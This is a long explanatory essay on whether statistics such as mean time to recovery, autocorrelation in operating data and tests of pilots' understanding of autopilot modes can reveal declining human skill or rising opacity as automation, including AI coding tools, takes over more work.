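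A few very long incidents cause most of this. At one company in Davidovič's data, the median incident lasted 67 minutes, but one in twenty lasted longer than 528 minutes. Incident durations roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. If the fit is good, the longest 5% of that company's incidents account for about a third of all its incident time, and the average is about 145 minutes, more than twice the median. Each group's average therefore depends heavily on how many of the long incidents it happens to get. With 100 incidents in each group, a rough calculation gives a 35% chance that a real 10% improvement will look like a deterioration, close to what the simulations found.

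A company watching for a competence gap has the same problem in reverse, because its mean time to recovery (MTTR) would quite often fall even if its engineers became 10% slower.

The VOID data show that skewed durations are also common at companies other than Google. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, companies had resolved 53% of the incidents in the first 1,800 or so reports within two hours, as far as outsiders could tell, and the rest formed a long tail. Nash also found no correlation between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was, apart from tiny effects at two companies. She gives the example of a company that took 116 hours to update some logs and wasn't very worried about it. So even if measurements correctly showed that recovery had slowed, they would not show that incidents were doing more harm.

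### Whether better statistics rescue the measure

Nash concludes that companies should stop using MTTR and analyse their incidents in depth. Verica's report went further and claimed that a 10% reduction failed to show up reliably in the average "regardless of sample size", as CSO reported. That is too strong as a general claim. If durations are log-normal with the spread above, then with about 1,800 incidents in each group, the group with the reduction would have the lower average 19 times in 20. Nash herself mentions a company with thousands of incidents whose results were closer to the truth, though still sometimes wrong. Her practical objection still holds, because a company can't enlarge its sample without having more incidents.

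*Measuring Incident Duration*, a response to Davidovič and VOID, accepts that the average is misleading but argues against abandoning durations. It takes the logarithm of each duration before comparing the groups, which stops a handful of long incidents from dominating. With 100 incidents in each group, about a year's worth, its simulations detected a 10% improvement only 8% of the time, a 25% improvement 36% of the time, and a halving of durations nearly 98% of the time. Detecting the 10% improvement reliably took 4,000 incidents in each group, or 80 years of data for a single organisation.

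The usual formula for the number of incidents needed in each period is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (ln r)²

where s is the standard deviation of the logged durations and r is the ratio of the new typical duration to the old one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The table assumes s = 1.2 for ordinary incidents, a little below the spread at Davidovič's company. It also assumes s = 0.6 for a standard drill in which every crew faces the same fault, a figure that is only an illustration.

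| Real slowdown | Incidents needed in each period (s = 1.2) | Drills needed in each period (s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,490 | about 620 |
| 20% | about 680 | about 170 |
| 50% | about 140 | about 34 |
| Doubling | about 47 | about 12 |

An organisation with 100 incidents a year would need nearly seven years of data both before and after a change to detect a 20% slowdown in recovery, but only about six months on each side to detect a doubling of recovery time. An airline or a power station may have far fewer takeovers. Halving the spread of recovery times cuts the number of recoveries needed by three quarters, which is a strong argument for drills. Testing the same crews before and after the change would usually reduce the number further.

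All of this assumes that logged durations form a bell curve. VOID's 2022 report found that they did at some organisations and not at others. In Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), the blogger argues for a power law, in which extremely long incidents are much more common than in a bell curve. He simulated 25 incidents a month from one unchanging distribution, yet the first year of monthly averages looked like a good start, a setback, months of steady improvement and then a collapse. But the data were invented, and the distribution he chose is so extreme that its variance is infinite. Collecting more incidents would help very little with durations like that.

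The same blogger later plotted 591 real incidents from 2025 at the internet company Cloudflare on a control chart, which flags points too far from the average. Several incidents exceeded the upper limit, and he concluded that the process is fundamentally unpredictable. The chart is weak evidence for that, because even a stable log-normal process with a log standard deviation of 1.25 would put about nine of 591 incidents more than three standard deviations above the average. Plotting the logarithms would be a fairer test.

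### When automation removes the easy incidents

People's average recovery time can rise simply because automation changes which incidents reach them, and a larger sample doesn't correct for this. Suppose a company's engineers handle 100 incidents a year, of which 80 are easy and take 20 minutes each, and 20 are hard and take 180 minutes each, for an average of 52 minutes. The company then automates the response to 70 of the easy ones. The engineers now handle ten easy incidents and 20 hard ones, so their average rises to 127 minutes, even though they have not become worse at the job. The total time spent in incidents has fallen from 5,200 minutes to about 3,900, counting one minute for each automatic fix.

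The company could just as easily miss a real slowdown. If it includes the 70 automatic fixes in the average, at a minute each, the average drops to 39 minutes. If the engineers then began taking 240 minutes instead of 180 on the hard incidents, the average would be 51 minutes, still slightly lower than before the automation arrived.

The Cloudflare post similarly argues that the more reliable a system becomes, the more complex its remaining failures are. The blogger bases this on reasoning, not measurement, but automation that works well on routine faults seems very likely to have some such effect.

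The company can reduce this bias by comparing incidents of similar difficulty. In the example, the recovery time for hard incidents stays at 180 minutes if competence is unchanged and rises to 240 if the engineers have slowed. The company has to sort incidents by what was known at the start, such as which component failed and how many others depended on it, because sorting them by recovery time would hide a slowdown. Some bias remains even then, since automation also tends to take the easier cases within each category. Standard drills avoid it because the organisers decide which faults people face.

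### Recovery times as AI does more of the work

Software development is a natural place to look for an effect because AI now writes much of the code that engineers must repair. DORA, a research group at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Teams that had adopted AI more fully moved more changes into service (higher throughput), but more of their releases needed urgent repair or unplanned follow-up (higher instability).

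The rise in instability does not show that recovery slowed, because DORA moved recovery time from stability to throughput in 2024, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). A team could score better on throughput by releasing more often, even if it took longer to recover, so the headline findings are compatible with recovery getting faster or slower. DORA's recovery measure also covers only recovery from failed releases.

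Two companies that sell software-delivery tools have published more direct figures. Harness (2026) surveyed 700 engineers and technical managers in five countries. Those whose teams used AI coding tools several times a day said they took an average of 7.6 hours to resolve an incident, compared with 6.3 hours for weekly users. The difference is about 20%, but it is based on respondents' estimates. The very frequent users were also three times as likely as weekly users to release code daily or faster (45% against 15%), so the two groups may well be repairing different kinds of failure.

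CircleCI (2026) used machine records instead. The typical team took 72 minutes to get a failed build working again, 13% longer than a year earlier, and the success rate on teams' main code branches fell to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years. The data cover nearly 28 million automated runs from over 22,000 organisations, so chance variation has little effect on the overall figures. But a failed build usually stops faulty code before it reaches customers, so a team may delay fixing it, and recovery time therefore depends on the team's priorities as well as its skill.

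Both sets of figures are consistent with engineers understanding AI-written code less well and taking longer to fix it, but more changes, harder faults or overworked staff would explain them equally well. A company could begin to separate these explanations by timing how long its engineers take to fix the same planted faults in a test copy of its service with the AI switched off, then repeating the test with comparable faults a year later.

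## Detecting slower recovery in operating data

Timing recoveries requires incidents or drills, which are rare in most safety-critical systems. Small disturbances are far more common. Throughout the day, gusts push aircraft off their altitude and changes in demand push power grids off their voltage, and each time something brings them back. If the return slows, ordinary operating records should show it, possibly well before anything fails.

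### Why slow recovery shows up in the readings

Take a quantity that a system holds near a target, such as the level in a tank, and let x(t) be its distance from the target at reading t. In the simplest model,

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

From one reading to the next, the system keeps a fraction φ of its old deviation and receives a new random knock. The fraction depends on the time between readings, Δt, and on the recovery time, τ:

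φ = exp(−Δt/τ)

Here τ is the time a deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its initial size if nothing else disturbs the system. This is a narrower meaning than τ has in a drill.

The correlation between each reading and the next, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ in this model. When a system recovers slowly, φ is close to 1, so each reading resembles the one before it. The system also deviates further from its target, because new disturbances arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. If the disturbances have variance s², the deviations have variance s²/(1 − φ²), which grows without limit as φ approaches 1.

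With one reading a second, a rise in the recovery time τ from 10 to 30 seconds raises the autocorrelation φ from 0.905 to 0.967 and the variance from 5.5s² to 15.5s², a factor of about 2.8. Rougher weather would also raise the variance, even if the system recovered just as quickly. Autocorrelation is less prone to this error, although it can also mislead if the disturbances come in long gusts.

As a system nears a loss of stability, the forces that restore it weaken and it recovers more slowly from disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) start from a standard equation, dx/dt = r − x², in which r is the remaining margin. The system rests at x = √r, and small deviations die away with a recovery time of 1/(2√r), which lengthens as r shrinks. When r reaches zero, the resting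 point disappears and the system moves abruptly to another state.

Because of the square root, recovery time gives a rather late warning. It doubles only once three quarters of the margin has gone, and by the time it has tripled, as in the example, eight ninths has gone.

### How many readings it takes

An estimate of φ from n readings has a standard error of roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). With 100 readings, that is 0.043 for the faster system and 0.025 for the slower one. The true difference of 0.062 is about 1.3 times its standard error, so the slower system will appear to be the faster one roughly one time in ten. With 1,000 readings, the difference is four times its standard error, and this error is very unlikely.

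A 100-second window covers little more than three recovery times of 30 seconds each, so it contains little recovery to measure, and taking ten readings a second would hardly help. The window has to be long compared with the recovery time, but a long window also delays the alarm and blurs the change it should detect. Boettiger and Hastings point out that averaging over a window assumes the system is steady within it, which is what is in doubt. They also warn against filling gaps in a record by interpolation, because the interpolated points resemble their neighbours and artificially raise the autocorrelation.

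### The drone experiment

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) report the clearest test on a controlled machine in *Early warning signals for loss of control*. They damaged the propellers of a small autonomous drone in steps. With 30% blade damage to one of its four propellers, the drone consistently lost control and shot upwards as its rotor speeds oscillated. At 15% this happened occasionally, in demanding conditions. At 10% the drone followed its course about as well as an undamaged one.

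The researchers completed 247 flights of about a minute each at 0%, 10% and 15% damage. The drone hovered, circled or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. They recorded the speed of each rotor, downsampled the data to 500 readings a second, removed slow trends and calculated the autocorrelation over windows of 0.6 seconds. They then compared flights using the median autocorrelation for each rotor, which gave four values per flight.

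The result is a probability of superiority, the chance that a value drawn at random from the damaged flights is higher than one drawn from the undamaged flights. A useless indicator would score 0.5. The score was 0.59 at 10% damage (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.63) and 0.76 at 15% (0.72 to 0.80). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the four rotors on one flight as independent.

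These scores are easier to judge as detection rates. If the damaged and undamaged values formed bell curves of equal width, 0.76 would correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 and 0.59 to about 0.3. An alarm that wrongly flagged 5% of the undamaged values would then flag about 26% of the values at 15% damage and 9% at 10% damage. These rates are only a rough guide because the damaged values were more spread out. One value from one flight is weak evidence, but combining rotors or flights should do better.

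The researchers damaged one propeller at a time to see whether its position mattered. Damage to the rear propellers raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. Engineers often treat such a drone as symmetrical, so a model of it could miss this difference. The method's main attraction is that it needs no model of the machine, so it can detect faults that a model would leave out.

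Van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that a rising value doesn't show how far away the loss of control is, or what is causing it. They also note that the value can be interpreted only against a baseline from the same system in good health, and if that system was already close to losing control, it may fail before the indicator moves noticeably. The choice of variable matters too. They used rotor speed because it is both the controller's output and what drives the drone, and they consider finding the equivalent in other systems an open problem.

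They also chose the window length by hand, and the effect weakened with longer windows. They did the calculations after the flights, and the 247 flights include no crashes. The experiment is good evidence that autocorrelation can reveal damage that isn't visible in the flight path, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a particular crash.

### False alarms and missed collapses

The drone team knew which flights were healthy and could repeat them, but someone monitoring a real plant usually has a single record and can't be sure which parts of it show healthy operation. Boettiger and Hastings worked out how much this limits detection, using a simulated animal population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice-core record of a glaciation.

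For each data set, they fitted one model of a stable system and another of a system steadily losing stability, then generated 500 simulated records from each model. They tested how well a rising trend in variance distinguished the two groups, compared with a likelihood method that fits both models to a record and determines which makes the readings more probable.

| Data set | Readings | Collapses detected at 5% false alarms: variance | The same: likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | The same: likelihood |
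|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

A method that detects 5% of collapses while raising false alarms on 5% of stable records is no better than chance. Variance did about that badly on two of the three data sets, even though the artificial records satisfied its assumptions. The likelihood method did much better overall, but it requires an assumption about what kind of collapse is coming, and its perfect score on the ice core shows only that it could distinguish between two fitted models.

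Real operating records may violate the assumptions behind this method. Boettiger and Hastings list three ways in which a system can collapse without the expected warning: a single large shock, a chance run of small ones, or a loss of margin too fast to show up as a trend. All three are familiar from accident reports. Heßler and Kamps, in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, add that real records are often short and coarse, with strong, correlated noise.

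In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) found few signs of slower recovery before seizures, although epilepsy had looked like a promising use for this indicator because doctors can record the brain continuously and seizures recur. They examined 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the record, then repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times to see what chance alone would produce. About one in seven brain sites showed a difference beyond what chance would explain, but at most of those sites the variance and autocorrelation pointed to faster recovery before a seizure. After further checks, only two or three patients showed signs of slowing, at 1–2% of their sites.

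Much of the variation in both indicators followed a 24-hour cycle. A control room also has cycles, such as shift changes and the daily rise and fall in demand, and an alarm that isn't adjusted for them would probably go off at the same time every day. The dispute over seizures isn't settled, though. Van Beers and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Maturana and others that proposes critical slowing down as a marker of seizure risk.

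Faster recovery can also precede a collapse. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) consider a system that behaves like a marble in a bowl that narrows while its rim stays the same height. The steeper sides return the marble more quickly, so variance and autocorrelation both fall, but the rim is closer. Halving the width makes an escape as likely within one hour as it used to be within four. In 5,000 simulations of a population losing its territory, both indicators fell by more than half on average before the population collapsed, so an engineer waiting for them to rise would have thought the system was becoming safer.

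The most direct test of whether slower recovery is a useful warning sign comes from honey bees. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three easily confused questions: whether the system can undergo the kind of collapse that slowing precedes, whether the available data could reveal the slowing, and whether detecting it would help anyone predict the collapse.

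In three models of a bee colony, the answer to the first question was yes. On the second question, simulations with a year of data showed no lasting significant signal in either variance or autocorrelation at any sampling rate. A reliable signal took about 1,600 days, far longer than a beekeeper can wait.

To answer the third question, the researchers used temperatures from ten Italian hives, five of them infested with mites. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. The scores below use the same scale as the drone results, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

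| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators with confidence. Still, anyone proposing a sophisticated indicator should have to show that it beats the plain average, which it did not do in this case.

### What power grids have shown

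Power grids are closer to the systems that concern safety engineers. Their phasor measurement units, which have synchronised clocks, record voltages and currents across a network many times a second. In *Estimating Dynamic Instability Risk by Measuring Critical Slowing Down*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2011) reported preliminary evidence of slowing in a simple grid model and in data from the western United States blackout of 10 August 1996. In *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) argued that phasor measurements alone could help to estimate how long a grid has before it becomes unstable.

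In the later simulations of *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013), recovery slowed consistently in three small grid models, but autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables. The variance of voltages at the points where customers draw power was more dependable. *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements* (2013) also favours voltage variance, for a different kind of instability in which the grid starts to oscillate.

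*Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) surveys earlier results and adds the autocorrelation of line currents to the useful signals. Generator speeds and several other variables generally gave signals too weak to act on, and some locations in the network gave no clear warning. An operator with a good instrument and the right calculation could therefore still miss the warning by measuring in the wrong place.

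In the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, there may also have been little gradual slowing to detect once the cascade had begun, because the grid's ability to control voltage fell in jumps. Generators had been helping to keep the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no net work but affects the voltage. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), each generator that disconnected took some of that absorption with it, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) recommends slowing as a warning that needs no model of the grid, but acknowledges that its method covers the loss of synchronism between generators, whereas the Iberian grid crossed a voltage limit.

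### How automation hides a weakening system

An automatic controller keeps certain readings steady, so those readings can hide a developing fault. If a tank has a slowly growing leak, for example, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each day to maintain the level. The level stays normal while the valve goes from 40% open to fully open, then falls because the valve can't open any further. The failure looks sudden to anyone watching only the level, but the valve position would have shown the problem weeks earlier.

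Bainbridge warned of this masking, which also explains why the drone's damage showed in its rotor speeds while its flight path still looked normal. Bees keep their hive at about 35°C in summer, and in several of the Italian hives the temperature held steady from August to October while the number of bees fell. Temperature predicted so little perhaps partly because the surviving bees were still controlling it.

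Good control can also hide how little margin is left. Van Beers and colleagues describe a controller that follows its target almost perfectly until a slower actuator, the part that carries out its commands, adds a delay. With the same settings, the controller now responds to deviations that have already changed, so it amplifies them and becomes unstable. The researchers see something similar in the loss of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737 that went into an uncontrolled descent shortly after take-off in January 2021. By their account, investigators found that faults had built up in the aircraft and that its control systems overcompensated and reacted late.

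A loss of operator skill is even harder to detect than a leak. In the simple model, the recovery rates of everything that corrects a deviation add together. Suppose the automation removes 18% of a deviation per second and the operators remove 2%, so the recovery time is 5 seconds. If the operators lose half their skill, the recovery time rises to only 5.3 seconds. Without the automation, it would have risen from 50 seconds to 100.

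Detecting the change from 5 to 5.3 seconds would take about 75,000 readings before and 75,000 after, or about 21 hours of data for each period at one reading a second. A plant that runs day and night could collect that much, but ordinary wear or a change in the weather could easily alter the recovery time by the same amount. The example also makes detection easier by assuming that operators make corrections all the time. In many control rooms, they make none while the automation is working, so losing their skill would not change the measured recovery rate.

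### From machines to people

These signals are therefore best suited to monitoring the machine. Where engineers have frequent readings, a healthy baseline and a variable that reflects the controller's effort, slower recovery is a reasonable ground for an inspection, as van Beers and colleagues suggest. It is relevant to how often the automation will fail and a crew will have to take over, but not to whether the crew will manage.

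An organisation can learn about the crew from such data only if it puts people in control. Van Beers and colleagues came close to this with a second drone, whose software leaves the pilot largely responsible for keeping it stable. Over 120 hovering flights, autocorrelation again rose with blade damage, up to 55%. So the signal can still be detected when a person is helping to control the system. But the researchers varied the propellers and not the pilot, and the readings reflect pilot and drone together.

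The corresponding test of skill would keep the aircraft the same and vary the pilot's recent practice. An airline could have pilots fly a simulator by hand through identical turbulence each time, for 17 minutes, which is long enough to take 1,000 readings at one per second. A longer recovery time a year later would suggest that the pilot had become slower at correcting deviations. The test would measure unaided skill on a finer scale than pass or fail. It remains a proposal, and it would not measure the mental skills that mattered more on flight 447.

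A test for slower recovery would also need to allow for pilots who overcorrect. If a pilot removes a fraction g of each deviation before the next reading, the autocorrelation φ equals 1 − g. A sluggish pilot with g = 0.1 has a φ of 0.9. A pilot with g = 1.9 overshoots, leaving a deviation nearly as large in the opposite direction, and has a φ of −0.9. Both are close to losing control and produce the same variance, but an alarm set for rising autocorrelation would rate the second pilot as better. Bainbridge's novices overshot in this way, and so did the pilot flying on flight 447 when he tried to level the wings. The test should therefore also measure variance and count a strongly negative autocorrelation as a bad sign.

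Van Beers and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Wang, Liu and Hu on early warnings of "cognitive tipping points" in pilots. Even if such warnings can detect failures of attention, which can happen within minutes, they may not detect the loss of skill over months.

Critical slowing down is only an analogy when applied to a whole organisation. The model requires one quantity with a target, readings at regular intervals, and a steady supply of similar small disturbances. Incidents occur irregularly and differ from one another. A daily count of the maintenance backlog would fit better, but if the department took ten days to absorb a surge of work, 1,000 readings would cover 100 such periods and span almost three years, during which staff, equipment and workload would all change. There is also no general reason to expect a tipping point. A team that loses 5% of its skill each year may just do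 its work 5% worse each year, without nearing a tipping point that would slow its recovery.

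## Measuring whether people can explain what the automation does

Timing a pilot's corrections may show that hand-flying skill is fading, but it doesn't show whether the pilot understands the autopilot. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote the researcher Earl Wiener as saying that pilots in computerised cockpits most often ask "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

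A manager can't track a complaint that a system is becoming "less explainable", but can track four more specific quantities:

- how often operators correctly predict what the automation will do next
- how far experts agree on why it did something
- what share of events they close without establishing a cause
- how long it takes them to reach an explanation.

These can change separately. Engineers might explain every odd event within a day while the pilots still can't predict the next one.

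### Predicting the next action

In a simulator session, the tester picks moments shortly before the automation changes what it is doing, asks the operator what will happen next, and records the answer. The tester then compares the answer with what the automation does, so no expert has to judge whether it was right.

The tester should report the share of the automation's changes that operators predicted and, separately, how often they predicted a change that didn't happen. Overall accuracy can hide missed changes. If the tester asks at 1,000 random moments and the automation changes what it is doing at only 50 of them, an operator who always answers "no change" scores 95% while missing all 50 changes.

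Asking operators how sure they are of their explanations also helps. One who is wrong but 90% sure is more worrying than one who admits to not knowing, because the confident operator is less likely to check.

The main weakness of the test is that the question gives away part of the answer. Someone who hears "What will the throttles do now?" knows that the throttles matter, which nobody points out on a real flight.

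### What pilots knew about their flight computers

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly a programmed route. It has many modes, each with its own targets and rules, and it sometimes switches between them without a command from the pilot.

An initial questionnaire went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. Of these, 45% agreed that there were still modes and features they didn't understand. The true share could be quite different, since pilots who found the automation confusing may have been more likely to reply. The pilots' descriptions of particular surprises are more useful. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but controllers kept them at 29,000 and the crew did not update the computer. When they reached the displayed point for starting their descent, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they had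 worked out why, the speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The aircraft then descended at 6,000 feet a minute as the computer tried to regain its planned path.

For the second study, 20 volunteer pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown computerised airliners for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers had planned where to ask questions and introduce failures. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the group did much worse on questions about how the system behaves.

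| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Say how the system holds its speed in one type of automatic descent | 8 |
| Name the two main mode messages that appear during take-off | 5 |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Include disconnecting the autothrottle when describing how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Give all three ways of cancelling the automatic approach mode | 3 |

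If the pilot pulls the throttles back below 64 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. Three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, so a direct question can prompt the right answer. One of the four pilots who gave the right answer would have passed a test that scored only actions, but he thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

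The result also depends on the pass mark. Only three pilots knew every way to cancel the approach mode, but 13 knew at least one. Seven of those 13 also suggested a method that doesn't work, and a pilot who tries that first while avoiding another aircraft loses time.

A result of five out of 20 pilots is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The study is therefore good evidence that many pilots had gaps in their knowledge, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many. One observer recorded the answers live, without video, so nobody could rescore them. The percentages also come from only one aircraft type in the early 1990s.

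The more lasting result may be that pilots did not know where their knowledge had gaps. Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys had led them to expect. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experience on the aircraft made a major difference on only three tasks. Pilots could get by with a few familiar modes, and the situations that would have exposed their mistakes seldom arose, so they learned little about the rest of the system from routine flying.

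### Whether experts agree on the cause

The simplest check after the automation does something odd is to give the same logs and recordings to two investigators who don't confer. Each decides whether the evidence explains the event and, if so, picks the cause from a list agreed beforehand. Their rate of agreement is calculated over every event in the sample, including those that one of them couldn't explain.

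Suppose two investigators classify 100 events. They agree that 70 are explained and 10 are not. Of the other 20, each investigator calls 10 explained that the other calls unexplained. Their raw agreement is 80%, but they would often agree even if they were guessing, because each calls 80% of events explained. Two people guessing at that rate would both say "explained" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "unexplained" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% of events. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually fill:

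κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With 100 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.60, so a change of 0.1 from one year to the next is weak evidence of a real change.

Kappa is misleading mainly because it depends on how common unexplained events are. In each row below, the investigators disagree on 20 events, split evenly.

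| Both say explained | Both say unexplained | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 |
| 79 | 1 | 80% | −0.02 |

An organisation's kappa could therefore fall sharply even though it had become much better at explaining events. It should publish the underlying counts next to kappa, so that readers can tell whether the investigators or the events have changed.

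Two investigators may also both mark an event as explained but name different causes. If they named the same cause in 50 of the 70 events, they agreed on only 60 of the 100 events. They could agree on every event and still be wrong, since people who took the same course tend to share its mistakes. Slipping in some simulator events with planted faults, whose causes are known, shows how often the investigators agree on a wrong answer.

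### Events closed without an established cause

Airlines have tracked a similar measure for decades: how often a workshop finds nothing wrong with an electronic unit that mechanics removed because it appeared to fail in flight. The workshop returns such units labelled "no fault found" (Aviation Today, 2005). At an industry meeting in September 1995, British Airways put its rate at 38% of units removed for apparent defects, costing £34 million a year. Thai Airways quoted more than 50%, according to Hardeman, who covered the meeting for Flight International. Both figures are old, and they came up while airlines were pressing manufacturers to act.

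Some of these units have intermittent faults that don't appear on the test bench, and others were never faulty. ARINC's *Guidelines for The Reduction of No Fault Found (NFF)* (2008), an industry standard, lists maintenance practices, operational factors, training and documentation among the reasons for unnecessary removals, and also recommends better component and system design. A mechanic whose aircraft leaves in 40 minutes may replace two units because there isn't time to find out which has failed, and the workshop will then probably find nothing wrong with one of them.

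*An economic analysis of false alarms and no fault found events* (Ilarslan, Ungar and Ilarslan, 2016) points out that nobody can tell which no-fault-found units are good and which are faulty, although probabilities can give the share of each. *The Right Stuff for Aging Electronics/Intermittence/No Fault Found* (2019) argues that a device most likely has a real physical fault if its no-fault-found rate rises with age.

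The no-fault-found rate is usually calculated as a share of units removed, which makes it awkward as a warning because it can rise when equipment improves. For example, an airline might remove 100 units, of which 62 have a fault that the workshop can find and 38 do not. If better equipment halves the real faults to 31 and nothing else changes, the rate rises from 38% to 55%, even though people understand the aircraft as well as before. Separate rates of removals with and without a confirmed fault, per 1,000 flying hours, would show that only the confirmed faults had changed.

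An organisation that wants to apply the idea to automation in general should decide beforehand what counts as an established cause. It should then take all the unexpected events from one quarter and count how many still have no established cause 90 days after they happened. Using only closed cases as the denominator would leave out the hardest ones, which are still open.

Staff can easily improve this figure without explaining more events. For example, they may be able to enter "System reset, operating normally" as a cause, although it only describes what somebody did. If managers press for fewer unexplained events, they will probably get more entries like this. An outside reviewer can estimate how many closed cases contain a real explanation by rereading a random sample.

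### The time needed to reach an explanation

Time to explanation should run from the event until an explanation passes a test, such as reproducing the behaviour in a simulator. Stopping when the team agrees on an answer would reward teams for settling quickly on a plausible explanation. As with recovery times, unsolved cases have to be counted, so the result should be the share of all events explained within a day, a week and a month.

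Longer times, like slower recoveries, may only reflect harder events or busier engineers, so standard planted faults are useful here too.

The time available to explain a fault matters as much as the time taken. In a drill, the share of crews who reach a correct explanation, or at least a safe holding action, before time runs out is therefore a better measure than speed alone. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart and damaged systems throughout the left wing, and the cockpit display listed 53 faults. The crew, which included three extra experienced pilots, spent more than an hour near Singapore working out what still functioned, then landed safely. They would have scored poorly on speed. But when one of the attitude systems on a West Air Sweden jet failed at night, the aircraft hit the ground less than two minutes later.

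### An opaque system or an untrained operator

Both flights come from *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026), a conceptual paper on airline crews facing situations they can't make sense of. Mohrmann separates "experienced opacity", where the crew cannot understand a rare but known situation, from "true opacity", where the system itself has become harder to understand. He expects both to get worse because crews lose knowledge, largely for the reasons Bainbridge gave, strict procedures make them less flexible, and more integrated and autonomous aircraft produce more situations that no procedure covers.

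The West Air Sweden crash is one of his examples of true opacity. The captain's display wrongly showed the nose rising fast, and briefly showed a warning that the two pilots' displays disagreed. But the designers had made the display remove clutter at extreme angles, so it removed the warning too. It then showed an instruction to push the nose down, which the captain followed. Each function made sense as a safety feature, but their interaction caused the confusion.

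Classifying a real accident is harder. Mohrmann suggests that the crew of Air France 447 may have faced true opacity, but notes that Airbus had given airlines guidance on lost airspeed readings a year earlier, so the problem may have been experienced opacity instead.

An organisation can learn more by asking different groups to explain the same events. The percentages in this table are invented and show the share of events each group explains correctly.

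| Operators as they are now | Operators after extra training | Designers with full logs | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 90% | Training |
| 30% | 35% | 90% | Information that operators don't get |
| 30% | 35% | 40% | The system itself |

If the designers do well and retrained operators don't, the next step is to show operators the designers' data. Sarter and Woods's pilots probably suffered from both poor training and poor displays. When the descent guidance signal failed, the cockpit indicated this by removing some symbols from the display, and a few pilots looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. About half of the pilots did not know what the failure would lead to. More training would have helped them understand the consequences, but a clear warning message would probably have done more to shorten the delay.

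Mohrmann proposes that crews assume they don't understand a situation until they have reason to think they do, and only then follow the standard procedure. He would train them to recover from surprise before acting, and to treat their beliefs about the aircraft as a model that may be wrong. This matters because a crew that wrongly assumes it understands a fault can do great damage in seconds. But Mohrmann says that making sense of a situation takes far more mental effort than following a checklist, and most faults are the ones the checklist was written for. Crews trained his way might also take longer to name an ordinary fault, so their explanation times could get worse while they became safer.

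He supports the proposal with seven accidents, six of them crashes. For each crash, he describes how the approach could have helped, but he doesn't test the approach. Seven selected cases also can't show how often crews who went straight to the checklist were right to do so.

### Explanations that satisfy but are wrong

People usually stop looking for a cause when they find an explanation that fits what they have seen, and several wrong explanations may fit. A tester can tell these explanations apart by asking for a further prediction. For example, a pilot who says that the autothrottle must be disconnected when aborting a take-off at 40 knots should also be able to predict that at 70 knots the throttles will stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who has only memorised the step probably can't.

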